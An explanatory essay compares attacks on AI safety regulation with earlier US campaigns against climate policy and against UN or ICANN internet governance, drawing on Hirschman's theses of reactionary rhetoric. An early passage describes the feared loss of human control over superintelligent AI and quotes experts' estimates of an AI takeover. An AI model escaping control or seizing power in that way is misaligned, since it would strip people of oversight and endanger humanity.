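# Attacks on AI Safety and the Earlier Campaigns against Climate Policy and UN Internet Governance

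## What does it mean for one political campaign to borrow from another?

Opponents of rules for artificial intelligence (AI) use arguments and labels that closely resemble those of three earlier campaigns in the United States. They opposed climate policy, a 2012 United Nations telecommunications conference, and the US government's decision to give up its oversight of internet names in 2016. The disputes have little in common technically. A climate treaty restricts burning coal and oil, while the 2016 decision concerned maintaining records such as the list of domain endings (.com, .org and so on).

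Even so, the campaigns' language overlaps. In July 2003 James Inhofe, the Republican chair of the Senate's environment committee, asked whether man-made global warming might be "the greatest hoax ever perpetrated on the American people". DeSmog's *That Time When Jim Inhofe Called Climate Change a Hoax* (2015) gives the line in full. In September 2016 Senator Ted Cruz warned that the Obama administration was about to give control of the internet to "an international body akin to the United Nations". Neylon's *Cruz' Speech To Senate 8 September 2016* (2016) reprints the official transcript. In September 2026 President Donald Trump wrote that the claim that AI "is going to take over the World" is "a Hoax", according to Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026).

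The later speakers may have borrowed from the earlier ones, or people who oppose regulation may make the same arguments independently. Telling which happened requires care about who was warning of what and which institutions were at issue.

### The warnings and the institutions

AI safety is the research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Its gravest warning is that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could pursue goals nobody intended, and that nobody could then switch it off. Those who give this warning call the danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

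Their estimates differ widely. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who in November 2025 put the chance of losing control above 90% if companies are allowed to launch superintelligence without a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. Dahlgren also cites Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research group, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40%, and Jonas Vollmer, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone and runs the world at 20%. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that some heads of AI companies have also urged restraint. Despite the range of estimates, opponents call all these people "doomers", a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe.

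Climate warnings have a much longer institutional record than warnings about AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, has produced scientific assessments for more than thirty years, longer than any scientific panel on AI. *The First Portrait of Climate Obstruction* (2024) reviews these assessments. The IPCC assesses published research and leaves emissions limits to governments, which set them in agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

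The internet disputes involved two quite different organisations. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications. Its members are governments, and they vote. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a private non-profit corporation in California that coordinates internet names and addresses, where governments mainly advise. *Ted Cruz incorrect about Obama giving control of internet to UN-like body* (Selby, 2016) explains that governments sit on an advisory committee, which sends a single non-voting liaison to ICANN's board. The board must take the committee's advice into account, and when it acts against that advice it must give reasons and look for an acceptable compromise. The committee must be unanimous to make a formal recommendation, so one country can block it.

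This is why Selby rated Cruz's comparison with the UN false. Brett Schaefer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a narrower and better claim than Cruz's. He told Selby that the 2016 plan would give governments more authority in ICANN than they had before, but not UN-style control.

### Templates, and the evidence for borrowing

A rhetorical template is a set of arguments, labels and tactics that campaigners can move from one policy dispute to another. In *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, the political theorist Richard Shorten (2015) uses a similar term, "rhetorical repertoire", because "repertoire" suggests both a performance and a stock of familiar techniques. Tracing a template means following its arguments, the actors who use it and their tactics, any of which can appear in a new campaign without the others.

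Arguments here include the labels that go with them. In his July 2003 speech, Inhofe (2003) said that fear drove the global warming debate more than science did, called the other side "alarmists", and cited magazine articles from the 1970s about a cooling planet to argue that earlier alarms had proved wrong. Very little of this is specific to the climate, so a speaker could keep the structure, change the nouns and use it against warnings about AI.

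Actors are the politicians, think tanks, companies, funders and media involved in a campaign. Tactics are how they use the arguments. Inhofe, for instance, cited three sympathetic scientists, S. Fred Singer, Richard Lindzen and David Wojick, as authorities against the mainstream view, and DeSmog describes this as a shrewd way to give his speech weight. An argument can spread to people who have never met those who first used it. An organisation can also enter a new dispute with its existing donors and methods but none of its old arguments. *The First Portrait of Climate Obstruction* sorts the opposition to climate policy by type of organisation and by short-, medium- and long-term strategy. It suggests that the results may help explain resistance to policy on other topics, which is a reason to look for transfer but not evidence that it took place.

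The evidence comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest.

1. The speaker draws the comparison. Basu reports that Trump explicitly put AI doomerism in the same category as climate change, so nobody has to infer that Trump connects the two. But Trump's list of supposed hoaxes also held the Russia investigation and Trump's own impeachments, and the nearest model for the AI version may be Trump's own habit of speech, with no debt to Inhofe. A comparison by the other side does not count here at all. Dahlgren likens AI safety to climate change as someone who wants both problems solved, and that reveals nothing about where the opponents got their material.

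2. The same person or organisation acts in both disputes. Trump announced the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2017 and attacked proposals for AI "guardrails" in 2026. A shared actor supplies a route by which arguments could have moved. It may also show only that someone who dislikes regulation dislikes it everywhere, and a large think tank with a position on most subjects will turn up in most disputes.

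3. Distinctive wording or a distinctive tactic recurs. The weight of such a match depends on how unusual the item is. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which sounds like a phrase one could trace. Yet Americans have coined "industrial complexes" of every kind since President Eisenhower warned of a military one in 1961, so the form alone points to no particular source.

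4. The arguments merely look alike. Inhofe quoted the French president Jacques Chirac, who had called Kyoto "the first component of an authentic global governance", in a speech that the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works published. Cruz later warned of a UN-like body in charge of the internet. Both men were making a sovereignty argument, the claim that an international body would take decisions that belong to a nation and its voters. Any international agreement invites that objection, and a senator can think of it without help.

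Grades of evidence can add up. An odd phrase used by someone who worked on the earlier campaign is much better evidence than either the phrase or the work history alone. But matches of the fourth grade may all have the same innocent cause, no matter how many there are.

### Hirschman's rival explanation

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the fullest account of that cause, first in the lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) and then in the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). In the lecture, Hirschman looked at the opposition to three waves of reform: the civil rights of the French Revolution, the extension of the vote in the nineteenth century, and the welfare state in the twentieth. The same few objections came back each time. He argued that this happened because opponents of a popular reform rarely attack its goal, which the public supports. They endorse the goal,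 sincerely or not, and argue that the measure will not serve it.

One of Hirschman's examples shows how similar arguments can arise with little copying. In 1833 the English writer Edward Bulwer-Lytton called the Poor Laws, which supported the destitute, the "arch-creator of distress". In 1984 Charles Murray wrote of American welfare programmes that "we tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead". Hirschman saw the same argument in both. But the idea was discredited for much of the time in between, and Murray's version struck readers as fresh. Starting from the same simple economics of incentives was enough to lead both men to the same conclusion.

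Hirschman sorted the objections into three theses.

Perversity is the claim that a measure will worsen the problem it addresses. Inhofe's 2003 speech includes a climate example from the climatologist John Christy, who argued that limits on energy use, as in the Kyoto Protocol, would keep poor Africans dependent on wood fires, which fill homes with smoke and strip the land of trees. Coal-fired electricity, he argued, would avoid both harms. In the internet dispute, Selby reports Cruz's warning that the 2016 transition would empower Russia, China and Iran to censor speech. But Milton Mueller, a scholar of ICANN, told Selby that the whole point of the transition was to keep domain names away from direct government oversight. Critics of AI licensing similarly argue that rules written to restrain the largest AI companies would entrench them by shutting out smaller rivals.

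Futility is the claim that a measure will make no difference. According to the White House transcript of his speech on leaving the Paris Agreement, Trump said that full compliance by every nation would lower the global temperature by only two-tenths of a degree Celsius by 2100, a "tiny, tiny amount." Inhofe had made the same argument against Kyoto in 2003, with a figure of 0.13 degrees. The AI version is usually that if American companies stop, Chinese companies will build the same systems anyway. The internet campaign fits only loosely. Cruz (2015) quoted the question "Why fix what is in no way broken?" from a *National Review* editorial, which presents the reform as needless rather than bound to fail.

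Jeopardy is the claim that a measure, even if it works, will endanger something valuable people already have. Trump told the Rose Garden audience that the United States could lose 2.7 million jobs by 2025 under the Paris Agreement. The Texas Tribune reported that Cruz told a Senate hearing in 2016 that "once the government's out of the picture, First Amendment protections go away". On AI, Trump has argued that any slowdown would squander the country's lead over China.

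All three theses appear in all three disputes, though one of the matches is loose. This overlap does not show that one campaign borrowed from another, because the theses cover nearly everything an opponent could say about a measure's effects. If a policy worsens the outcome it was meant to improve, it is perverse. If it has little or no effect on that outcome, it is futile. If it improves the outcome, an opponent who accepts the goal has to point to a loss somewhere else, which is jeopardy in a broad sense. Even someone who had never heard of Kyoto or ICANN would end up making one of these arguments.

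The strength of a match as evidence of borrowing is the probability of seeing it if the later campaign borrowed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the later campaign worked alone. If the match is that opponents in both campaigns said the rule would backfire, both probabilities are close to one. Their ratio is then also close to one, so the match is almost no evidence of borrowing.

The theses don't belong to one political camp either. Hirschman noted that any group out of power will use them, especially perversity and futility, against whatever the people in power propose. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) finds them on both the left and the right. It also finds them in recent arguments against "nudges", which are small changes in how officials present choices to the public. An essay on Hirschman in The New York Review of Books calls them the standard objections to "any and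 all proposals for reform".

The word "hoax" fits none of Hirschman's three theses. Hirschman's typical opponent accepts the goal and disputes the means, whereas Inhofe and Trump disputed the danger itself. Shorten argues that Hirschman attended only to reasoning and neglected two other means of persuasion that Aristotle described, the appeal to emotion and the appeal to the speaker's character. Labels such as "alarmist" and "doomer" persuade largely by these two means. Shorten's own list of reactionary appeals is indignation, decadence and conspiracy, the last of which covers "hoax". But Shorten finds these appeals throughout the history of the political right, so a charge of conspiracy is also too common to establish borrowing without a more specific link. Shorten also cautions that people use rhetoric to persuade themselves as well as others, and that a speaker who reuses an old argument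 may sincerely believe it.

A stock argument may also be true. PolitiFact judged Trump's figure of two-tenths of a degree "broadly accurate", though lacking context. Hirschman thought perverse effects were much rarer than claims about them. He gave the example of seat belts, which may make some drivers careless but are unlikely to increase total deaths. Even so, in a later essay for The American Prospect, he told reformers to take all three objections seriously, because opponents are good at spotting real dangers.

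In the same essay, Hirschman also examined reformers' stock arguments. He thought the one they could most easily drop was the claim that disaster will follow unless the public accepts a reform, and he advised them to argue from what is right and just instead. People who warn about the climate or AI can hardly take that advice, because preventing disaster is the reason for the reform. Their case depends on the evidence for the forecast, even if it resembles older alarms.

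## How did opponents of climate policy make alarm itself the problem?

Global warming entered American party politics at the end of the 1980s, and companies that sold or burned fossil fuels began to organise at about the same time. In 1989 some of them formed the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group with Exxon on its board. Over the next decade think tanks, foundations and sympathetic media joined them in what sociologists call the climate countermovement. Its members disputed the science, objected to the cost of limiting emissions and, increasingly, questioned the character of the people giving the warnings. They called warnings of severe harm "climate alarmism", a term that turns attention from the climate to the person who is worried about it.

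### From cost to doubt

The opponents' own papers show that their arguments about cost and about the science overlapped. A 1989 Exxon strategy memo recommended more emphasis on costs and "political realities". In 1991 coal and electricity companies set out to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)", a method tobacco companies had used earlier. Yet by the spring of 1998, a few months after governments had agreed the Kyoto Protocol, some strategists thought their side had relied too much on arguments about cost.

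Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, drafted the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) with people from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity firm Southern Company and several conservative think tanks. They thought the economic objections to the Kyoto Protocol were valid but politically weak, because a country that complained only about the cost looked selfish. They argued that the United States would be in "a stronger moral position" if they could show that the science did not support Kyoto.

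A Charlton Research poll of 1,100 "informed Americans" encouraged opponents of climate policy. The pollsters told respondents that some scientists saw too little evidence to blame a long-term change in climate on human activity, and 58% then said they were more likely to oppose Kyoto. Respondents heard no reply to that claim, so the figure measures how well the message worked, not what they thought beforehand.

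The team proposed to recruit five scientists who were new to the public debate, train them to deal with the media and regularly send newspapers articles by scientists. The largest item was a $5 million Global Climate Science Data Center, whose staff would offer Congress and reporters an alternative to the IPCC and respond to "claims from the scientific alarmists". Victory would come when average citizens and the media recognised uncertainties in climate science, and when Kyoto's supporters appeared "out of touch with reality".

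The plan leaked that same month, according to Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan*. Walker was still looking for someone to fund it, and the draft does not show that anyone carried it out in full. Nor does it show that the people who wrote it privately accepted the science. They wrote that "most true climate scientists" agreed with them, and may well have believed it.

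ExxonMobil's record is harder to explain as sincere doubt. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the company they merged into: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", which are paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles, from The New York Times. They recorded whether the writers of each document acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by people. They counted doubt about the warming as reasonable in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubt about the human cause as reasonable in those from 1995 or earlier, because the IPCC had only just reached those conclusions.

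Among the documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal ones acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12% of the newspaper advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. The internal figure depends heavily on the allowance for the documents' age. Without it, 61% of the internal papers both acknowledged and doubted human-caused warming. In 1997 Mobil told the newspaper's readers that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". Two years earlier it had helped to write an internal primer for the Global Climate Coalition which found the contrarians' alternative explanations unconvincing.

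Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, objected that the study covered less than 3% of the companies' advertorials and blurred the line between Exxon and Mobil. In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on global warming, and that a further check of 1,448 advertisements strengthened the result. The objection about separate companies matters most for Mobil, which ran the advertisements of the 1990s. On this point, Supran and Oreskes cited a 1983 Mobil report whose writers had already described how burning fossil fuels could warm the planet and flood coastal cities, while noting considerable uncertainty about how bad the effects would be.

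In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz gave Republicans advice much like Walker's. He thought voters saw no scientific consensus and would change their minds about warming if they came to believe the question was settled, so his memo told Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". *Before Rubio, Before Luntz* (Halperin, 2013) summarises the memo as a plan to deny that climate change was happening, which goes further than the passage it quotes. Like Walker's group, Luntz thought the economic argument was weak with ordinary Americans. He also preferred "climate change" to "global warming" because it sounded less frightening.

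### The charge of alarmism

Luntz called Kyoto supporters who warned of disaster "Calamity Janes" and said they used "scare tactics". Mobil had used the same idea in a 1995 advertisement headed "The sky is not falling", which Supran and Oreskes quote. Mobil told readers that environmentalists had made their point over the previous thirty years and that there was "no longer a need for alarmists". PR Watch's *Dirty Is Clean, Gray Is Green* quotes a later memo in which the House Republicans' communications office urged members to stress that "extremists are screaming 'Doomsday!'" Luntz eventually disowned the 2002 memo, but in Frontline's *Frank Luntz* he still calls advocates of action on warming "hysterical".

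Others can check a scientist's forecast of a metre of sea-level rise against tide gauges and ice sheets, but calling the scientist an alarmist doesn't address that evidence. It implies that the scientist is alarmist by temperament or wants to frighten people, and would have made the same forecast whatever the evidence was. The label also puts a researcher with a cautious central estimate in the same group as an activist who expects civilisation to collapse. It is awkward to rebut because any further evidence of danger sounds like more alarm.

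Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, measured how common such attacks were. They collected 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs had published between 1998 and 2020. Volunteers sorted a sample of paragraphs, with at least three people reading each one, and the researchers used their decisions to train a language model and a simpler statistical classifier. They then ran the two together on about 4.6 million paragraphs. The software found contrarian claims in 515,005 of them and sorted the claims into five categories:

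- Global warming is not happening.
- Human greenhouse gases are not causing it.
- Its effects are not bad.
- Solutions will not work.
- Climate science or the climate movement is unreliable.

Claims that warming is not real, not human-caused or not harmful were the least common. Early in the period, the think tanks attacked solutions about as often as they attacked the science or the movement. After 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and climate legislation looked likely, they attacked solutions more often. In the second quarter of 2009, as the House prepared to vote on a bill to cap emissions, more than 40% of the think tanks' claims were that climate policy would do harm. The bloggers mostly attacked the science and the scientists throughout the period.

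In 2005, the think tanks' attacks on reliability shifted from complaints about models and data toward accusations of alarmism, bias, hypocrisy and corruption. These accusations first peaked in 2006 and 2007, when Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* won an Academy Award and Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC. They peaked again in late 2009, during the "Climategate" affair, after someone stole and published climate scientists' emails. *Foundations of climate change denial* (2025) links the new emphasis to these controversies and adds that the older claims continued.

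The study is better evidence of the direction of these changes than of their size. In a test on paragraphs with corrected labels, the software missed 39% of the attacks on the movement and 45% of the claims that policy is harmful. Coan and colleagues also had to merge charges of alarmism with charges of conspiracy because their coders had trouble distinguishing them, so the study does not show how often the charge of alarmism appeared alone. The coders came from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts contrarians, though they did not see who had written each paragraph. They recorded a claim whether or not it was true.

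The 2021 software worked only on writers already known to be contrarian, and it could identify only one claim per paragraph. *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (2026) describes a newer version without those limits. Its developers applied it to the US Congress and found that contrarian speech there was increasing.

Opponents of climate policy can attack solutions without disputing the science. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve arguments people use to justify doing little about climate change while accepting that it is happening. Some people shift responsibility to others, as when the British politician Nigel Farage objected to closing smelters and refineries in a country that produces 1.8% of the world's carbon dioxide. Others say future technology will make regulation unnecessary, emphasize the harm that policy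 would do, or treat the problem as unsolvable. Lamb and colleagues drew the list from their own expertise and refined it using media coverage from four countries and testimony to the Massachusetts legislature. The list shows the range of these arguments but not how common they are.

"Discourses of Climate Delay" concedes that arguments for delay often contain partial truths and that people may offer them in good faith. A miner who fears losing a job and a coal company that cites the miner's job may make the same argument. If advocates label both "delay", they can dismiss real hardship much as their opponents dismiss the real danger of climate change.

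### The money

Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* reports a 2014 study by the sociologist Robert Brulle, which put the combined income of the climate countermovement's organisations at an average of just over $900 million a year. That figure includes income for all their work, and the largest organisations also work on taxes, health care and many other issues.

Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Obstructing action*, tried to estimate how much non-profit organisations spent on climate work. They identified 128 organisations and collected more than 615,000 documents from their websites. For each organisation and year, they worked out what fraction of the documents dealt mainly with climate or energy, and multiplied it by the organisation's spending. Contributions to the whole group averaged $616 million a year from 2003 to 2018. The estimate for climate work was $36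 million a year, with a peak of $57 million in 2012.

The estimate is based on a rough guess that a document about the climate costs as much to produce as any other. Brulle and colleagues also left out trade associations and the companies' own advertising. The $36 million is therefore not the total cost of the campaign, and its difference from the earlier $900 million does not show that spending collapsed.

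Brulle and colleagues could not identify the source of 74% of contributions. Of the foundation grants they could trace, 13.7% came through Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund, which pass on money without naming the original donors. Coan and colleagues found that think tanks with a larger share of money from ten central donors spent more of their effort attacking the science and the movement. But that comparison covered only 14 think tanks, and the donors may have chosen groups that already held those views.

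The biggest recipients were the American Enterprise Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Hoover Institution, all general conservative institutions. The top fifth of organisations by spending provided about 60% of the climate money, but only 8.3% of their documents were about climate or energy. Much of the campaign therefore came from permanent organisations that already had staff, donors and press contacts.

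### Sovereignty, from Byrd-Hagel to Agenda 21

Opponents also asked who would make the decisions. Histories of that argument usually start with the Byrd-Hagel resolution, sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Senate passed it by 95 votes to none on 25 July 1997 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). The senators resolved that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that bound rich countries unless developing countries also took on commitments in the same period. The text in the Congressional Record (1997) for 12 June also includes a request for a detailed analysis of the costs of any treaty that came to the Senate.

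The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) contains no charge that the UN was seizing power. It set conditions that negotiators could in principle have met, and it did not bind the president. Its listed sponsors include both Carl Levin, a liberal Democrat from Michigan, and Jesse Helms, one of the most conservative Republicans.

Campaigners still made considerable use of the Byrd-Hagel resolution. According to the Congressional Record for 25 July, the Senate debate on the day of the vote included an article by the Republican politician Jack Kemp titled "A Treaty Built on Hot Air". In August, *Seizing the High Ground* (Lewis 1997), a memo on rhetoric for Kyoto's opponents from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called the resolution a shot "across the bow" that made it harder for President Clinton to negotiate and sell a treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Road to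 Kyoto* shifted the argument to sovereignty by asking "Who will write the new regulations?" For Americans, it would have been their own government, since Kyoto set national totals and let each country choose how to meet them. By the 2009 Copenhagen summit, Lieberman was arguing for Heritage, in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, that the 1997 conditions applied to every later climate negotiation.

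Opponents aimed the stronger charge, that climate policy was a pretext for world government, at other texts. One was Agenda 21, a nonbinding plan for sustainable development that 178 governments, including that of President George H. W. Bush, adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It covers poverty, waste, fresh water and land use as well as the atmosphere. Two decades later, the far-right John Birch Society and Tea Party activists were presenting it as the hidden source of local planning rules and bicycle lanes.

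In January 2012 the Republican National Committee called Agenda 21 a plan for "global political control", and that summer the party's platform rejected it as "erosive of American sovereignty". Alabama passed a law against property restrictions traceable to Agenda 21. Ted Cruz, then a candidate for the Senate, warned on a campaign website that it would abolish golf courses, grazing pastures and paved roads. Four years later Cruz issued warnings about ICANN, which makes him a direct personal link between the climate and internet campaigns.

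In October 2009 the British climate sceptic Christopher Monckton told an audience in Minnesota that the draft treaty for the Copenhagen climate talks would create a world government. He had found the word "government" in a negotiating text, in a passage about how member states would supervise new arrangements for climate funds. The Copenhagen accord had no legal force and did not create a world government.

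Opponents' worry about sovereignty had some basis. Chirac had described Kyoto as a piece of global governance, and a binding treaty limits, by design, what a later Congress can do. But a country can also withdraw. Trump called the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement "a reassertion of America's sovereignty" when he announced it in 2017, and no international body could stop it.

### The failed predictions

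Failed forecasts were some of the opponents' best material. In 2019 the Competitive Enterprise Institute published *Wrong Again*, a collection of press cuttings by Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy. It includes forecasts from the 1960s of famine, forecasts of a coming ice age, which Inhofe had also brought up, and forecasts that the Arctic Ocean would be free of summer ice by the 2010s. Walker had listed both men as contributors to the API plan 21 years earlier.

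Some of the criticism was right. In its 2007 assessment the IPCC said that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, a date with no proper scientific basis, and it had to admit the error in 2010. In December 2009 Gore cited a projection that the Arctic might lose all its summer ice within five to seven years, but there was still summer ice seven years later. Climate scientists also complained about exaggeration. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected to studies that treated the highest emissions scenario as the expected future even though it had become increasingly implausible.

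Scientists reply that the collections mix magazine articles and activists' speeches with mainstream forecasts, and leave out the forecasts that did well. Thomas Peterson and colleagues (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, reviewed research papers from 1965 to 1979 and found 7 that predicted cooling and 44 that predicted warming. Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 global temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later observations. Ten matched, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for changes in emissions and other influences that the modellers could not have foreseen.

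That is a much fairer test than a collection of cuttings, but it covers only temperature, and many of the cuttings concern famines, drowned islands and refugees. A physicist who predicts the warming correctly may still have little idea how many people it will displace.

### What happened to US climate policy

Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, even though American negotiators had won the emissions trading and the credits for carbon-absorbing forests that they wanted. Bush also dropped a campaign promise to regulate carbon dioxide. Philip Cooney, a former American Petroleum Institute lobbyist, then became chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality. He and other officials there edited the government's strategic plan for climate research, making at least 294 changes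 that played up uncertainty or played down the human role in climate change.

Congress came closest to limiting national emissions in June 2009, when the House narrowly passed the Waxman-Markey bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. The bill stalled in the Senate. President Obama tried regulation instead, but the Supreme Court suspended the main rule on power plants in 2016 before it took effect. President Biden brought the country back into the Paris Agreement in 2021, but Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. The one large climate law that passed, in 2022, subsidised clean energy but did not cap emissions. Congress cut back many of those subsidies in 2025.

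The campaign did not cause all of this. The 95–0 Byrd-Hagel vote came nine months before the API plan, and senators from coal-mining and car-making states had their own reasons for their votes. Coan and colleagues found that think tanks stepped up their warnings about harmful policy when a climate bill appeared, and again just before a vote. That fits a deliberate effort to defeat the bills, although commentators generally write most about a bill when it is in the news. Party leaders' statements also shifted public opinion, and some leaders needed no prompting from think tanks. Whatever the causes, Congress has not enacted an economy-wide limit on greenhouse gas emissions in the nearly thirty years since Byrd-Hagel.

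## Was the UN trying to take over the internet in 2012?

In 2012, opponents of regulation warned that governments meeting in Dubai that December could hand control of the internet to the United Nations. UN officials complained that the warnings were exaggerated. The roles were reversed in the climate dispute, where opponents of regulation accused the other side of raising false alarms.

### A treaty about telephone calls

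The meeting was the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT). The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, convened it to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty. When the treaty was written, state monopolies ran most of the world's telephone networks. For each international call, the caller's country paid the receiving country at an agreed rate, often well above the real cost. People in rich countries made more of the calls, so the payments subsidized poorer countries and brought them hard currency, as Pepper and Sharp of the network-equipment company Cisco explain.

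The 1988 treaty also let operators make private arrangements outside these rules. Companies used that freedom to build the international links that the internet grew on. The internet helped ruin the payment system, because people could make calls online. The United States had already left the system in 1997. By 2012 some governments wanted to recover the lost income. Others, including Russia and China, wanted more say over what people could read online.

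### What governments and telephone companies proposed

Russia made the boldest proposal. The first version of the Russian Federation's *Proposals for the work of the conference* (2012), dated 13 November, would have given each state a "sovereign right to manage the Internet within their national territory". Four days later, Russia submitted a revision that gave states "equal rights to manage the Internet", including the power to allot, assign and take back names and addresses. ICANN and other non-governmental bodies do that work. Russia also wrote that governments, companies and civil society should all take part in running the internet, so the text did not plainly call for governments to run it alone.

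A contributor to CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, thought the phrase "equal rights to manage" either was redundant, since governments could already take part in ICANN on equal terms, or described a plan to replace the existing bodies with an intergovernmental one.

Arab states wanted to add "processing" to the treaty's definition of telecommunications. Robert McDowell, a Republican member of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), argued that this small change would bring the whole internet under the treaty, because computers on the network constantly process data.

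Europe's large telephone companies, through their trade association ETNO, instead wanted the treaty to endorse "the principle of sending party network pays". CircleID's *The ETNO Proposal* (2012) gives the clause in full. The principle resembles telephone billing, in which the caller's network pays. When a viewer requests a film online, a company such as Netflix sends it, so the network carrying Netflix's traffic would owe a fee to the viewer's operator.

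The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, objected in detail in *ETNO Proposal Threatens to Impair Access to Open, Global Internet* (2012). Networks commonly swap internet traffic without charging each other, and CDT cited a survey of more than 142,000 such agreements, 99.5% of which had no written contract. CDT argued that if senders had to pay, companies might stop serving poorer countries where the fees exceeded what they could earn. ETNO said it wanted a reference point for commercial negotiations and no increase in regulation. It complained that content companies were taking a growing share of the revenue without contributing to the networks.

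This was mainly a dispute between two groups of companies about money, but campaigners often presented it and the Russian proposals as a single threat. European governments rejected their own operators' plan before the conference began. Ermert (2012), in *Sources*, reported in October that the joint body of 47 European states had left it out of its submission. But Arab and African states brought similar payment clauses to Dubai.

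### The campaign

McDowell had already published an article called "The U.N. Threat to Internet Freedom" in The Wall Street Journal in July 2010. It was partly about a domestic dispute over the FCC's own plan to regulate broadband. The Daily Signal, the Heritage Foundation's news outlet, relayed McDowell's warning that the plan could lead to international regulation by the ITU. The legal scholar Marvin Ammori (2010) wrote in *Questions for FCC Commissioner Robert McDowell on his International Legal Expertise* that the article would probably earn a law student an F.

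McDowell returned to the subject in the same newspaper on 21 February 2012 with *The U.N. Threat to Internet Freedom* (McDowell, 2012), which warned that a new treaty could give the UN "unprecedented powers over the Internet". He repeated an estimate, without naming its source, that about 90 countries might support regulation, seven short of a majority of the ITU's 193 members. He also pointed out that no country had a veto.

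McDowell's best evidence was a remark by Vladimir Putin. According to McDowell, Putin said in June 2011 that he and his allies aimed to establish "international control over the Internet" through the ITU. A footnote to McDowell's later testimony to Congress, in *Fighting for Internet Freedom* (McDowell, 2013), gives the full quotation. Putin was thanking the ITU's head, Hamadoun Touré, for several ideas, including international control. He then called global control over the exchange of information a priority, so McDowell was right about Russia's sympathies. But the shortened version presented Putin's praise for someone else's idea as a declared plan.

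On 31 May a House subcommittee held a hearing on the coming conference, transcribed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *International Proposals to Regulate the Internet* (2013). Mary Bono Mack, a California Republican, warned of a UN "power grab", and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said an international authority would put US sovereignty at risk. Henry Waxman, the committee's senior Democrat, said there was "no daylight" between the parties or between Congress and the Obama administration. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols and worked for Google, also testified. Viana (2012), in *New Battle Brewing At ITU Will 'Determine The Future Of The Internet'*, reports his view that the open internet had "never been at higher risk". He worried most about small changes to the treaty that could have large effects later.

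The State Department's witness, Philip Verveer, was much calmer. He agreed that intergovernmental control would be a mistake, but said that no pending proposal would give the ITU direct authority over internet governance and that a damaging outcome was very unlikely. A Russian attempt to start from a new text had already failed. Verveer thought many of the remaining proposals were sincere efforts to preserve the old telephone payments. McDowell cited the Arab definition as proof that the danger was real. He also mentioned a code of conduct that Russia and China had proposed at the UN General Assembly, but conceded that such proposals might not technically be part of the Dubai negotiations.

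The members agreed on a position for different reasons. Blackburn used the hearing to attack the FCC's rules for American broadband networks, and McDowell agreed with her that the FCC should close its proceeding on reclassifying internet service. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, compared the American position to "an international net neutrality", the kind of policy Blackburn opposed.

The ITU's secrecy helped to unite them. It kept many conference documents from the public, and McDowell told the hearing that even his own office had trouble getting some of them. Outside groups could pay roughly $35,000 to join the ITU and see certain papers. In June two researchers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University, opened WCITLeaks, a website where people could post conference documents anonymously. Civil society groups from countries including India, Brazil, Egypt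 and Kenya signed a letter asking for openness. They were complaining about who could take part, and people could agree with them without believing that the UN was about to take over the internet.

The House passed Bono Mack's resolution against international control of the internet on 2 August. In the autumn Google opened a "Take Action" site, where it asked the public to support a "free and open" internet. SiliconANGLE (2012) credited Google's campaign with bringing the dispute to public attention. Google also had money at stake. McDowell told the May hearing that foreign officials who wanted charges on popular websites most often named Google, iTunes, Facebook and Netflix.

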